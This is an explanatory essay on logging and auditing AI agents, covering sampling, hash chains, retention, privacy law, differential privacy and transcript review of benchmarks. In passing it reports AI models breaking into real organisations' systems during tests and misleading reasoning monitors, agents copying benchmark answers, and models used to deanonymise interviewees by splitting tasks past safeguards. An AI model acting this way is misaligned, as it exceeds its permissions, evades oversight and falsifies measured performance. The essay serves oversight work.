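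Summarising is a riskier way to select what to keep. Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, reports a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that logs can look complete but fail in a real incident because the data arrives late, lacks key details, has unreliable timestamps or consists of summaries that prove inadequate once an analyst investigates. CISA also treats an AI-written account of an event as derived data, and says an agency should preserve its connection to the original record. A shop that has a model summarise each conversation and then deletes the conversation can no longer check whether the summary was right.

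The argument for logging full content is that it is hard to predict what an investigator will later need to know. Storage is rarely an obstacle for a small operator, since 100,000 runs a year at 50 kilobytes each take up about 5 gigabytes. Logs of long agent runs can grow much faster, because the scaffold resends the conversation so far to the model at every step. If each of 100 model calls adds 1,000 tokens, the run contains 100,000 tokens of new text, but storing the full input of every call takes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about 5 million. Storing each message once, and listing which messages the model received in each call, avoids this fifty-fold duplication. The list is necessary because scaffolds sometimes shorten or drop old messages, and an investigator needs to know what the model received at the time.

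Privacy is the more serious objection. OpenTelemetry recommends recording content directly in spans only where the volume is manageable and the storage complies with applicable privacy rules, for example in systems not yet in service. For systems in service with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately and leaving only a reference in the span. An engineer can then look into a slow response without seeing the customer's message, which an investigator with permission can read by following the reference.

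AWS adds that personal details should be removed, or redacted, before anything is stored, and warns that they and passwords end up in reasoning traces by accident. Redaction protects customers but can't be undone. If the software removes order numbers as personal data, nobody can establish that the customer asked only about order 1182. Replacing each order number with the same code wherever it appears would let reviewers see which entries refer to the same order without storing the number itself.

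An organisation can log different activities at different levels of detail. Chan and colleagues want more information collected where the risk is higher, and suggest that agents trading in financial markets be monitored at least as strictly as human traders. For the refund agent, the shop could reasonably log full content during testing. Once the agent is in service, the shop could log metadata for every run and tool calls for every run that moves money, and keep full transcripts in a separate store for as many runs as it can justify.

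### What a random sample keeps

When an organisation can't keep every transcript, the simplest alternative is to keep a random share. Suppose it keeps each transcript with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, and a fault occurs in 20 runs. The chance of losing all 20 transcripts is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In general, if a fault occurs in *n* runs and the organisation keeps a share *p*, the chance that no example survives is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

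| Share of transcripts kept | Chance that none of 20 examples survives |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 14% | 5% |

With a 1% sample, a fault has to occur about 300 times before the shop has a 95% chance of holding at least one example. An investigator who wants to know what the failed runs had in common needs at least two. If the fault occurs 20 times, the chance of having two or more is under 2%.

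The shop has to sample whole runs. If the software keeps each of the eight steps in run 5521 with an independent probability of 1%, the chance of keeping all eight is 1 in 10¹⁶, and the archive will consist of fragments. Even whole runs are too small a unit for patterns that stretch over several conversations, such as one customer trying the same trick every week. For these, it is better to pick 1% of customers and keep everything from them, although a fault that affects only one customer will then probably be missing from the archive.

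Random sampling is a good way to measure how often things go wrong. In the earlier example, where the shop's true failures rose from 500 to 750 while its failure reports fell, a careful reader of a 10% sample would find about 50 failures in the first year and about 75 in the second. The sample would correctly show an increase, and chance alone would rarely produce one that large. A 1% sample would contain about 5 failures and then 7 or 8, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The manager could also estimate the capture rate by comparing the number of failures reported with the number estimated from the sample.

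### Rules that keep the risky runs

Most organisations will want a better chance of capturing serious faults than a small random sample gives. They can keep every run that meets certain criteria and a random share of the others. The shop might keep all runs in which the agent paid out more than $100, a tool rejected a call, or an employee stepped in.

Some of these rules depend on how the run ended, so software can't apply them at the start of a model call. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available at that point for deciding whether to keep the record: the type of operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. None of them shows whether the call will go wrong. To keep the runs that went wrong, the scaffold has to hold every transcript until the run ends, or for days if the rule depends on a customer complaint. Alternatively, OpenTelemetry's conventions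 let a developer set up a separate upload of the full content, which should run regardless of the sampling decision about the span.

Rules also change the mix of runs in the archive. Suppose 5,000 of the shop's 100,000 runs meet a rule and the shop keeps 1% of the other 95,000.

| | Runs | True failures | Transcripts kept | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that meet a rule | 5,000 | 200 | 5,000 | 200 |
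| All other runs | 95,000 | 300 | 950 | about 3 |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 5,950 | about 203 |

Someone who simply counts the failures in the transcripts will get a rate of 3.4%, nearly seven times the true rate of 0.5%. They will also conclude that almost all failures involve large payments, rejected calls or staff, when 60% involve none of these. The spending limit distorted the failure reports in the same way.

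Weighting can correct the total. Each failure in the rule group counts once and each in the random group counts 100 times, which gives 200 + 3 × 100 = 500. This works only if the shop records, with every transcript, the probability of keeping it and the rule that applied at the time. The estimate is also imprecise because the random group contains only three failures. If it had happened to contain one, the estimate would be 300, and if six, 800. A shop that cares about this number should keep fewer transcripts by rule and more at random.

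The random sample can also catch problems that the rules miss, because a rule covers only trouble its author anticipated. The customer who got a wrong answer about the return period and left satisfied would trigger none of the shop's rules, so the log would keep that conversation only if random sampling picked it.

### Hash chains

A log is only useful as evidence if its readers can trust that nobody has changed it since. One common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns text of any length into a number of fixed length, the hash, which serves as a fingerprint: change one character of the text and the hash comes out completely different. In a chain, the software calculates each record's hash from the record itself and the hash before it:

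> h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the new record, h_{i−1} is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function.

A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. Each record is a refund amount, and each hash is the remainder when 31 times the previous hash, plus the refund amount, is divided by 997. The chain starts from 7 and the first refund is $40, which gives 7 × 31 + 40 = 257. Since 257 is less than 997, the first hash is 257. The last column shows what a checker would calculate if someone later changed the second refund from $65 to $25.

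| Record | Hash written at the time | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1: refund of $40 | 257 | 257 |
| 2: refund of $65 | 56 | 16 |
| 3: refund of $80 | 819 | 576 |

The checker computes 16 where the file has 56, which shows that record 2 or its hash has changed. Record 3 no longer matches either, although nobody changed it. This toy version has only 997 possible hash values, so different records will often share one. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so finding a different record with the same hash is practically impossible.

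Anyone who holds the whole file can change a record and recalculate every hash in the chain, and the new hashes, 257, 16, 576, are as consistent as the originals. Only someone who had already written down the original hash, 819, can detect the change. The latest hash must therefore be deposited regularly with a party that the log's owner doesn't control. Records written since the last deposit remain unprotected, so a daily deposit leaves up to a day's entries open to rewriting.

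*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a free software package by Brian Kuan that builds such a chain for agents. The package adds one line for each tool call, model call, approval or access to data, and anyone can check the file without a key or the vendor's permission. An outside "witness" stores the latest hash and the number of records, so it can vouch for a log without reading it or seeing customers' messages. Kuan intends to fund the work by selling a witness service. The current users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

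Halo-record keeps the arguments of tool calls only as hashes and redacted summaries. An investigator can use these to confirm that a message they already have is the one the agent received, but not to recover a missing message. A log like this can help check whether a full transcript stored elsewhere has been altered, but by itself it would answer few of the questions in the first table.

The other limit is that a chain protects only what the software recorded. If the software never logged a refund, every hash will still match. The hashes will also match if an entry was false when it was written. The remedy is to compare the log with records that someone else keeps. If the payment company's books show three refunds for run 5521 and the agent's log shows two, the log is missing an entry. The model provider's bill can serve the same purpose, since it covers every model call, including any that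 the shop's software didn't log.

To prevent tampering as well as detect it, AWS recommends keeping the logs that matter most to regulators in storage that locks records against alteration. Whatever the storage, the agent must not be able to write to its own log, because a log it can alter is weak evidence of what it did.

### A setting that switched off the flags

An ordinary configuration mistake can leave records missing. Anthropic has outside contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. In August 2026, it disclosed that the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not worked on the contractors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

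The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic, so no flagged conversation went to any reviewer. A list of flagged conversations is a failure summary, and for eleven months it captured none from these platforms. To anyone watching the list, that would have looked the same as good behaviour, which made it hard to notice that the blocking was off.

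Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could review them later. It had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

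If Anthropic had kept only a random 1% of these transcripts, the chance of losing all 62 would have been 0.99⁶², or about 54%. Even with every transcript, the review could miss dangerous conversations, because staff read only those the model had marked.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse increased the real-world risk. It also wrote that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, and it raised its February estimate of the risk its models pose from "very low" to "low".

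Blocking and recording should have separate switches, so that a team with a good reason to turn off blocking doesn't lose the recording. Someone should also test the recording, for example by sending a harmless message every day that ought to trigger a flag. This would have revealed the fault within a day if anyone had checked for the resulting record. According to Zorz, CISA's checklist for agencies includes whether they can detect when their logging has degraded. Even without a test, the zero should have looked suspicious, because some people on these platforms had the job of provoking the conversations that the classifiers flag.

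### Network logs of test environments

A network log records which outside computers a machine connected to and when, and is separate from the transcript. The difference between the two became important after Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

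In a letter of 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, and 21 other members of Congress asked Anthropic to release the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They also asked why Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had not noticed the break-ins, and what its logging and monitoring procedures were. Casar wrote again on 2 September, calling Anthropic's reply insufficient (Casar, 2026). He asked specifically whether anyone had collected network logs of the test environments, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He also asked whether anyone at either company had seen unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July, when Anthropic began its review. He set a deadline of 15 September.

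Anthropic does not appear to have publicly answered the question about network logs. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published two days before the second letter, describes changes to containment and monitoring, including a pause in testing to harden the environments. These changes concern later tests. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a long assessment of the incidents and released the full transcript of one of them, but the transcript is a different record from the one Casar asked about.

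The same assessment shows why the question was a good one. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, it found more runs with internet access, including one with a fourth break-in, from January 2026, that had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them for a model to review.

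A network log would have identified the affected runs more directly, because each entry means that a machine tried to connect, whereas a web address can appear in a transcript just because a model mentioned it. The log also records the destination of a connection whatever the model writes about it. In the most serious incident, the model repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic found that new monitors that read the reasoning traces would have missed the case because the reasoning misled them too.

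Network logs would not have been enough on their own. A test machine may legitimately need to connect to some outside computers, so somebody has to list the permitted ones in advance. Connections are also usually encrypted, so the log shows where the data went but not what it was. To learn what the agent did there, an investigator has to match the connection to the transcript, which again requires a shared identifier or at least reliable clocks.

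Casar asks who reviewed the logs, which matters as much as whether they exist. His letter cites OpenAI's report on a similar incident, in which an internal team saw unauthorised communication by the company's models in late May but nobody escalated it.

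## Privacy costs and how long to keep logs

Of the 100,000 transcripts the shop could store in a year, about 99,500 are of conversations that went well. The main purpose of the log is to explain the other 500, but the customers whose conversations went well bear most of the loss of privacy, whereas a shutdown record has almost no effect on their privacy.

### What a full log exposes

In a court brief asking a judge to protect users' conversations, OpenAI (2025) wrote that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters, ask about their immigration status, manage their money and investigate news stories. The company had an incentive to make the logs sound sensitive, but it also wrote that its opponents had never disputed this description. According to the brief, some conversations also contain business secrets or legally privileged material.

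An agent's log can expose even more, because it includes the results of tool calls. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a free hour for a meeting, and the agent searches the employee's mailbox. The log may then contain a letter from a colleague's doctor, a draft contract and a password that the IT department sent to a new recruit. The colleague never used the agent and probably doesn't know the log exists.

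The model has to receive this text to do its job, but the company running the agent may choose not to store it, as Chan and colleagues note. Once the company stores a copy, someone can steal it, or a court can order the company to hand it over.

### Why removing names often fails

The usual precaution is de-identification, in which software strips out names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI's brief points out that a conversation about someone's finances is still private after that. A reader may also be able to work out who wrote it, because ordinary details narrow the field quickly. Imagine a message from a nurse with twins who moved to a city of 100,000 people within the last year. If 1 in 50 residents is a nurse, 1 in 100 has twins and 1 in 20 is a newcomer, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of residents who fit is

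> 100,000 × 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1

Software that looks for names and numbers would leave all of these details in place.

Language models have made it easier to match such details to a real person. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, 125 of them with scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific scientific works. In some cases the names on the work were enough to identify the interviewee uniquely. The attack took only a few plain-language prompts. The models' safeguards did not prevent it, because an attacker can split the task into steps that each look harmless.

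Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish descriptions of the work they talk about. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews. In one version, which never mentions identifying anyone, the model works out what public records a person in that occupation tends to leave, pulls matching details from the transcript, and searches the web for works that fit. At first, 61 cases returned a named individual. These were only candidates, because the same transcript can lead to different people on different runs, especially if the person has a common job.

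Anthropic chose to publish these interviews. A company's private log is harder to obtain, but anyone who obtains one can use the same tools on it. Replacing each customer's name with a consistent code can even help an attacker, because the code links all of that customer's runs and lets the attacker combine details from them.

### European rules on keeping and deleting

The EU's AI Act requires detailed records from "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems work in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

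None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier, according to the National Law Review. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

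The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already limits the logging of personal data. Article 5 allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep them in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires, though the GDPR sets no general number of days. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. Replacing names with codes doesn't exempt a log from the GDPR if someone could reasonably link the coded data back to a person.

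On paper, the two laws mostly fit together. The AI Act's six-month retention rule applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. The Act requires records of events, which need not include every word of a conversation. Full transcripts are the difficult case because an auditor may badly want them, but the Act doesn't clearly require them. An organisation that keeps them must be able to explain why, and the chance that they might be useful one day is a weak reason.

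The shop's refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the six-month minimum for keeping logs probably wouldn't apply. If the shop has European customers, it has to justify how long it keeps logs by its own needs, such as handling complaints.

### What AI providers keep

The company that supplies the model may also store the text that the shop logs for a while, usually to check for abuse. The table gives the standard terms that three large providers published in late 2025. An API is the interface a business's software uses to send requests to a model.

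| Provider | Consumer chats | Business requests through the API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years for users who allow training | Up to 30 days |
| Google | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | 55 days |

All three had exceptions. Anthropic, for example, could keep flagged conversations for up to two years. These terms can change quickly (Anthropic introduced its five-year period only in 2025), so a business should rely on its current contract rather than a table like this one.

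The three companies also offered forms of "zero data retention" to business customers who qualified. The provider processes a request without storing its text afterwards, usually with exceptions for legal duties and suspected abuse. This removes one copy that could leak. But the provider then can't help fill a gap in the shop's own log, so a shop that chooses zero retention should test its logging first.

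### Choosing a retention period

Logs need to be kept for longer than it takes someone to notice a problem, or the transcripts will be gone before an investigation begins. A 30-day limit would have deleted the transcripts of both the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the fourth break-in during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests before anyone noticed either problem. Even six months would have been too short for the break-in, which went unnoticed for about seven months.

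Suppose half of all faults are noticed within 60 days, half of the rest within the next 60, and so on. If the shop keeps transcripts for R days, the fraction of faults noticed only after their transcripts are deleted is 2^(−R/60).

| Retention | Share of faults discovered too late |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 71% |
| 90 days | 35% |
| 180 days | 13% |
| 365 days | 1.5% |

In this model, keeping logs for 180 days instead of 30 means they are still available when another 58% of the faults are discovered. Keeping them for 365 days adds a further 11%. Real delays may well have a longer tail, since some faults stay hidden until an unrelated review uncovers them. The shop can estimate its own delays from the dates of past faults and the complaints that revealed them, but the estimate will leave out faults that nobody has found yet.

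The shop could reasonably keep a random 1% of full transcripts for a year and delete the rest after 90 days. The sample would let it apply a new definition of failure to old runs. It could also keep records of tool calls that moved money for a year.

### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

A court can also override a retention policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted conversation logs so they could show how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

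In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. Four months later OpenAI still had not said it would. Wang (2025), in *Order*, then directed the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Users could no longer count on deleted chats disappearing within 30 days. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in September 2025. OpenAI told business customers with zero-retention agreements that the order did not affect them because it had not stored their text.

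The publishers also wanted to read the logs. They proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024, but excluded business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

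The smaller sample still let the publishers estimate fairly precisely how many conversations were relevant to their works. They and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. Even with 200 examples, chance would typically shift the estimated rate by only about 7% (√200 ÷ 200). The original proposal would have made the estimate more precise but exposed 70 times as many conversations. However, a sample of 20 million might contain no examples of something rarer, such as ChatGPT reproducing one particular article.

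Then the two sides disagreed about how much of the sample the publishers should see. OpenAI proposed searching the sample for distinctive phrases and handing over only the matches. Researchers could study the rest through labels and other metadata. OpenAI argued that the users had no part in the case and no chance to object, and that the court had protected the same kind of private information in the Times's own chat logs. In a letter that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes, the company compared the demand to digging through millions of people's Gmail accounts. The publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2025), called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

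Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She reasoned that even those without copied articles were relevant, because OpenAI's defence relied on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. A search would still have produced a failure rate, since both sides knew the size of the sample. But the publishers could not have checked what the search missed, such as an article that ChatGPT had lightly reworded.

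District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding it neither clearly wrong nor contrary to law, as the ABA Journal reports in *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*, Stein considered the privacy interest weaker than in secretly recorded phone calls because users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI. He also relied on the reduced sample, the de-identification, and an existing court order that limited who could see the material. The voluntary disclosure argument does not cover the people users wrote about, since they had disclosed nothing.

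OpenAI had already delivered a version in December 2025, after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions. That is more than 1,200 per log on average, based on Wang's figure of 15.4 million logs. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January, a week before the deadline for collecting evidence. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* states that it complied with the order and set access controls to prevent the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

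In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and continued to do so after Wang's order. They also allege that it replaced more than a million conversations in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

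If the allegation about replacements is right, the sample may be biased, which matters beyond the court case. People may be more likely to delete chats that embarrass them or that involve getting around a paywall. If so, replacing deleted chats with surviving ones would leave those kinds of chats underrepresented. The publishers argue that the final sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched their articles from the web.

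The court does not appear to have decided on sanctions. In early November, the publishers were also still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright claims, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

The way OpenAI stored its logs made the dispute harder. According to the publishers, it kept them in searchable tables for 30 days before deleting or compressing them. OpenAI said in its brief that it could see only limited metadata, such as the date, without decompressing each conversation. The archive therefore carried the privacy risk of billions of stored conversations, but nobody could easily search it for the few that mattered. The publishers allege, however, that OpenAI could search a separate set of 78 million de-identified chats all along. An organisation that keeps old logs should check each year that it can still search them,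 and should delete any that it can't.

### What each remedy destroys

All the common ways of protecting people in a log remove some evidence or put it out of someone's reach.

| Remedy | What it destroys | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The removed words, for every later reader | The order of events and the remaining text |
| Short retention with a legal hold | Every older transcript that nobody had yet recognised as important | Recent runs in full, and anything under the hold |
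| Restricted access | Nothing in the log, but most people can no longer check it | Everything, for the few who have permission |
| Aggregate analysis | Individual runs, once the company deletes the originals | Common patterns and rough totals |

Redaction software can remove details that reviewers need if it isn't set up to keep them. The publishers complain that redaction removed some of their names and web domains from even the second version of the ChatGPT sample, and they needed to search for those terms. Before redacting a whole archive, the shop could redact 50 transcripts and ask an employee to find the orders each customer mentioned. If the employee can't, the software is removing too much for the shop to investigate refunds.

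A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting material that may matter to a dispute or investigation. Combining holds with short retention protects the most people's privacy, because nearly every conversation is still deleted on schedule. But a hold can save only what still exists when someone issues it. To save transcripts sooner, the shop can give its customer service staff a button that exempts a transcript from deletion as soon as a complaint arrives.

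Restricting access preserves the most evidence, so it is the best choice for rare and serious faults. It also leaves the most data for a thief or a court to obtain. The shop should therefore combine it with deletion, and record who opens each transcript and why.

### Clio and its successors

Aggregate analysis lets a company learn what happens across many conversations without having employees read them. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model first extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software then groups similar conversations, and the model writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and the model checks the remaining summaries for anything that might identify a person. Analysts see only the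 groups that remain.

In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It can also reveal patterns across conversations. For example, Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though each conversation could look ordinary by itself.

Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use AI at work. OpenAI took a related approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), in which software classified users' messages and researchers did not read them. Clio's protections rely on a model following instructions and on a minimum group size, neither of which mathematically guarantees privacy. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed Urania, a version of Clio with such a guarantee.

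The minimum group size can hide rare faults from an auditor. If Clio's operator requires at least 50 accounts in a group, a fault that affected 20 customers will never appear as its own group. At best, it will be included in a larger one with a harmless title such as "refund questions". The method is good for finding out what an AI system mostly does, but much weaker for finding the few times it did something terrible.

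### Adding noise to a count

The guarantee that Urania offers is differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them also contains one more person's records. A random procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

> Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

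The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so adding or removing one person can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. Someone who sees the result learns little about whether that person was in the data, even if they already know everything about everyone else.

For a count, the standard method is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides:

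> p(x) = (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b)

To get the scale b, divide the most that one person can change the count by ε. If each person adds at most one and ε = 0.5, b = 1/0.5 = 2. Adding a person then shifts the curve by at most 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/2), the limit the definition allows. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × b, or about 2.8, and is within 6 of zero 95% of the time.

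Suppose a delivery company publishes, from its agent's logs, the number of customers who asked about late parcels and the number to whom the agent revealed a stranger's address.

| | Asked about a late parcel | Saw a stranger's address |
|---|---|---|
| True count | 40,000 | 4 |
| Where the published count falls 95% of the time | 39,994 to 40,006 | −2 to 10 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the true count | 0.007% | 71% |

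The noise makes no practical difference to the first count, but the second could easily come out as 0 or 8. If the address fault had never happened, the published count would still be 4 or more about 7% of the time.

The problem gets worse when an auditor searches for faults without knowing which ones to expect. Suppose the company publishes noisy counts for 1,000 types of fault, with each customer counted under at most one type. If none of the faults had occurred, noise alone would raise about 68 of the counts to 4 or more. To reduce these false alarms to about one, the auditor would have to ignore every count below roughly 12.4. A real fault that affected four customers would then have less than a 1% chance of reaching that threshold.

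The company could choose a larger ε. At ε = 2 the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 0.7, which makes a count of 4 fairly clear, but one person's presence can then make a result up to 7.4 times as likely. If one customer can account for ten of the runs in a count, the noise at ε = 0.5 has to be ten times as large, with a standard deviation of about 28. Privacy loss also adds up over repeated releases, so ten separate counts of the same people at ε = 0.5 can bring the total ε to 5.

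Protecting individuals therefore reduces accuracy most for the rare failures an auditor is looking for. Even an exact count of 4 would not explain why the agent revealed the addresses. The delivery company could publish noisy totals and let a small number of named investigators read the four transcripts under restricted access. This would protect nearly all of its customers well, but the people whose addresses leaked would have to let the investigators see them too.

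## Reading transcripts beside test scores before release

Reading transcripts intrudes least on privacy before release, when the customers in them are usually simulated. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically checked tasks, and often publish only the share of tasks passed. This score is a failure summary, because it counts failures but leaves out how each run passed or failed. As Wynne and Ududec (2025) point out in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a pass rate alone also doesn't show whether more engineering would let the agent solve more tasks.

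In a paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Kirgis and colleagues argue that a score isn't credible unless someone has analysed the logs behind it. They read hundreds of logs from well-known benchmarks, compared their findings with reports from safety organisations, and grouped the problems under three threats.

### Three threats to a score

A score can overstate or understate the ability it is supposed to measure. Some agents that had to answer factual questions by searching the web found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. Other agents failed because the test environment lacked ordinary software. The research group Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. On another benchmark, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated one model's accuracy by 17%.

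A score can also be accurate and still predict real use badly. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed a popular benchmark, often for poor style or readability. A limit on how much text an agent may process can instead make a score understate how well the agent would perform in real use, since a company with a larger budget might get much better results.

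Finally, an agent can pass a test while behaving dangerously, and the score will hide it. In a test of web agents that had to follow a written policy, nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved a violation of that policy. A company that chose its agent by score would have counted those tasks as successes.

### Faulty tasks in an airline test

Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on τ-Bench Airline, a test from the company Sierra for customer service agents. Another model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a policy document while looking up and changing bookings in a database. The researchers ran 13 models on the test's 50 tasks.

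The usual score is pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts at a task. It is a strict measure: an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of only 0.8⁵, or 33%. If an agent tries task *i* a total of nᵢ times and succeeds cᵢ times, the estimate over T tasks is

> pass^5 = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from n. With seven successes in eight attempts, a task contributes 21/56, or 37.5%.

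The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed more often. They used these to write rules for spotting faulty tasks. Two models then applied the rules to the transcripts, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had database or grading errors, including a seat-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

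Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original figure is 48% below the corrected one, so the paper describes performance as "under-elicited by nearly 50%", meaning the test had captured only about half of what the agents could do.

The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks (2 × 20.8 − 40.0), which fits the explanation that correct work could not pass. But the researchers began with tasks that agents failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whatever the reason for the failures. They also removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them, so the 40% is the agents' score on the other 25. The individual faults are stronger evidence than the doubled score, because anyone can check them by comparing an answer key with a policy.

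The transcripts also showed a weakness that pass^5 doesn't show. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for something the policy didn't allow. Some agents gave in and granted a credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline would care a great deal about this difference, since real customers will learn which agent they can persuade to break the policy.

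### Passes that agents did not earn

In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe how a model in training at the AI company Poolside jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%. That score would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, but its results on other benchmarks hadn't changed. SWE-Bench Pro tests agents on changes that programmers have already made to real software, and the test environment still contained the project's later history, which included the answers.

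The problem affected more than one company. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit at Cursor in which a model read 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which runs had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web. Cursor then removed the project history, blocked most internet access and reran the test. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own coding model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

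Copied fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus's original score (63% of 87.1), but blocking them lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus could apparently have solved the task without copying in roughly three-quarters of those cases. An auditor who struck out every copied pass would have reported a score of about 32%, far below the roughly 73% Opus scored when copying was blocked. Transcripts can show that an agent copied an answer, but finding out whether it needed to requires a new run with copying blocked.

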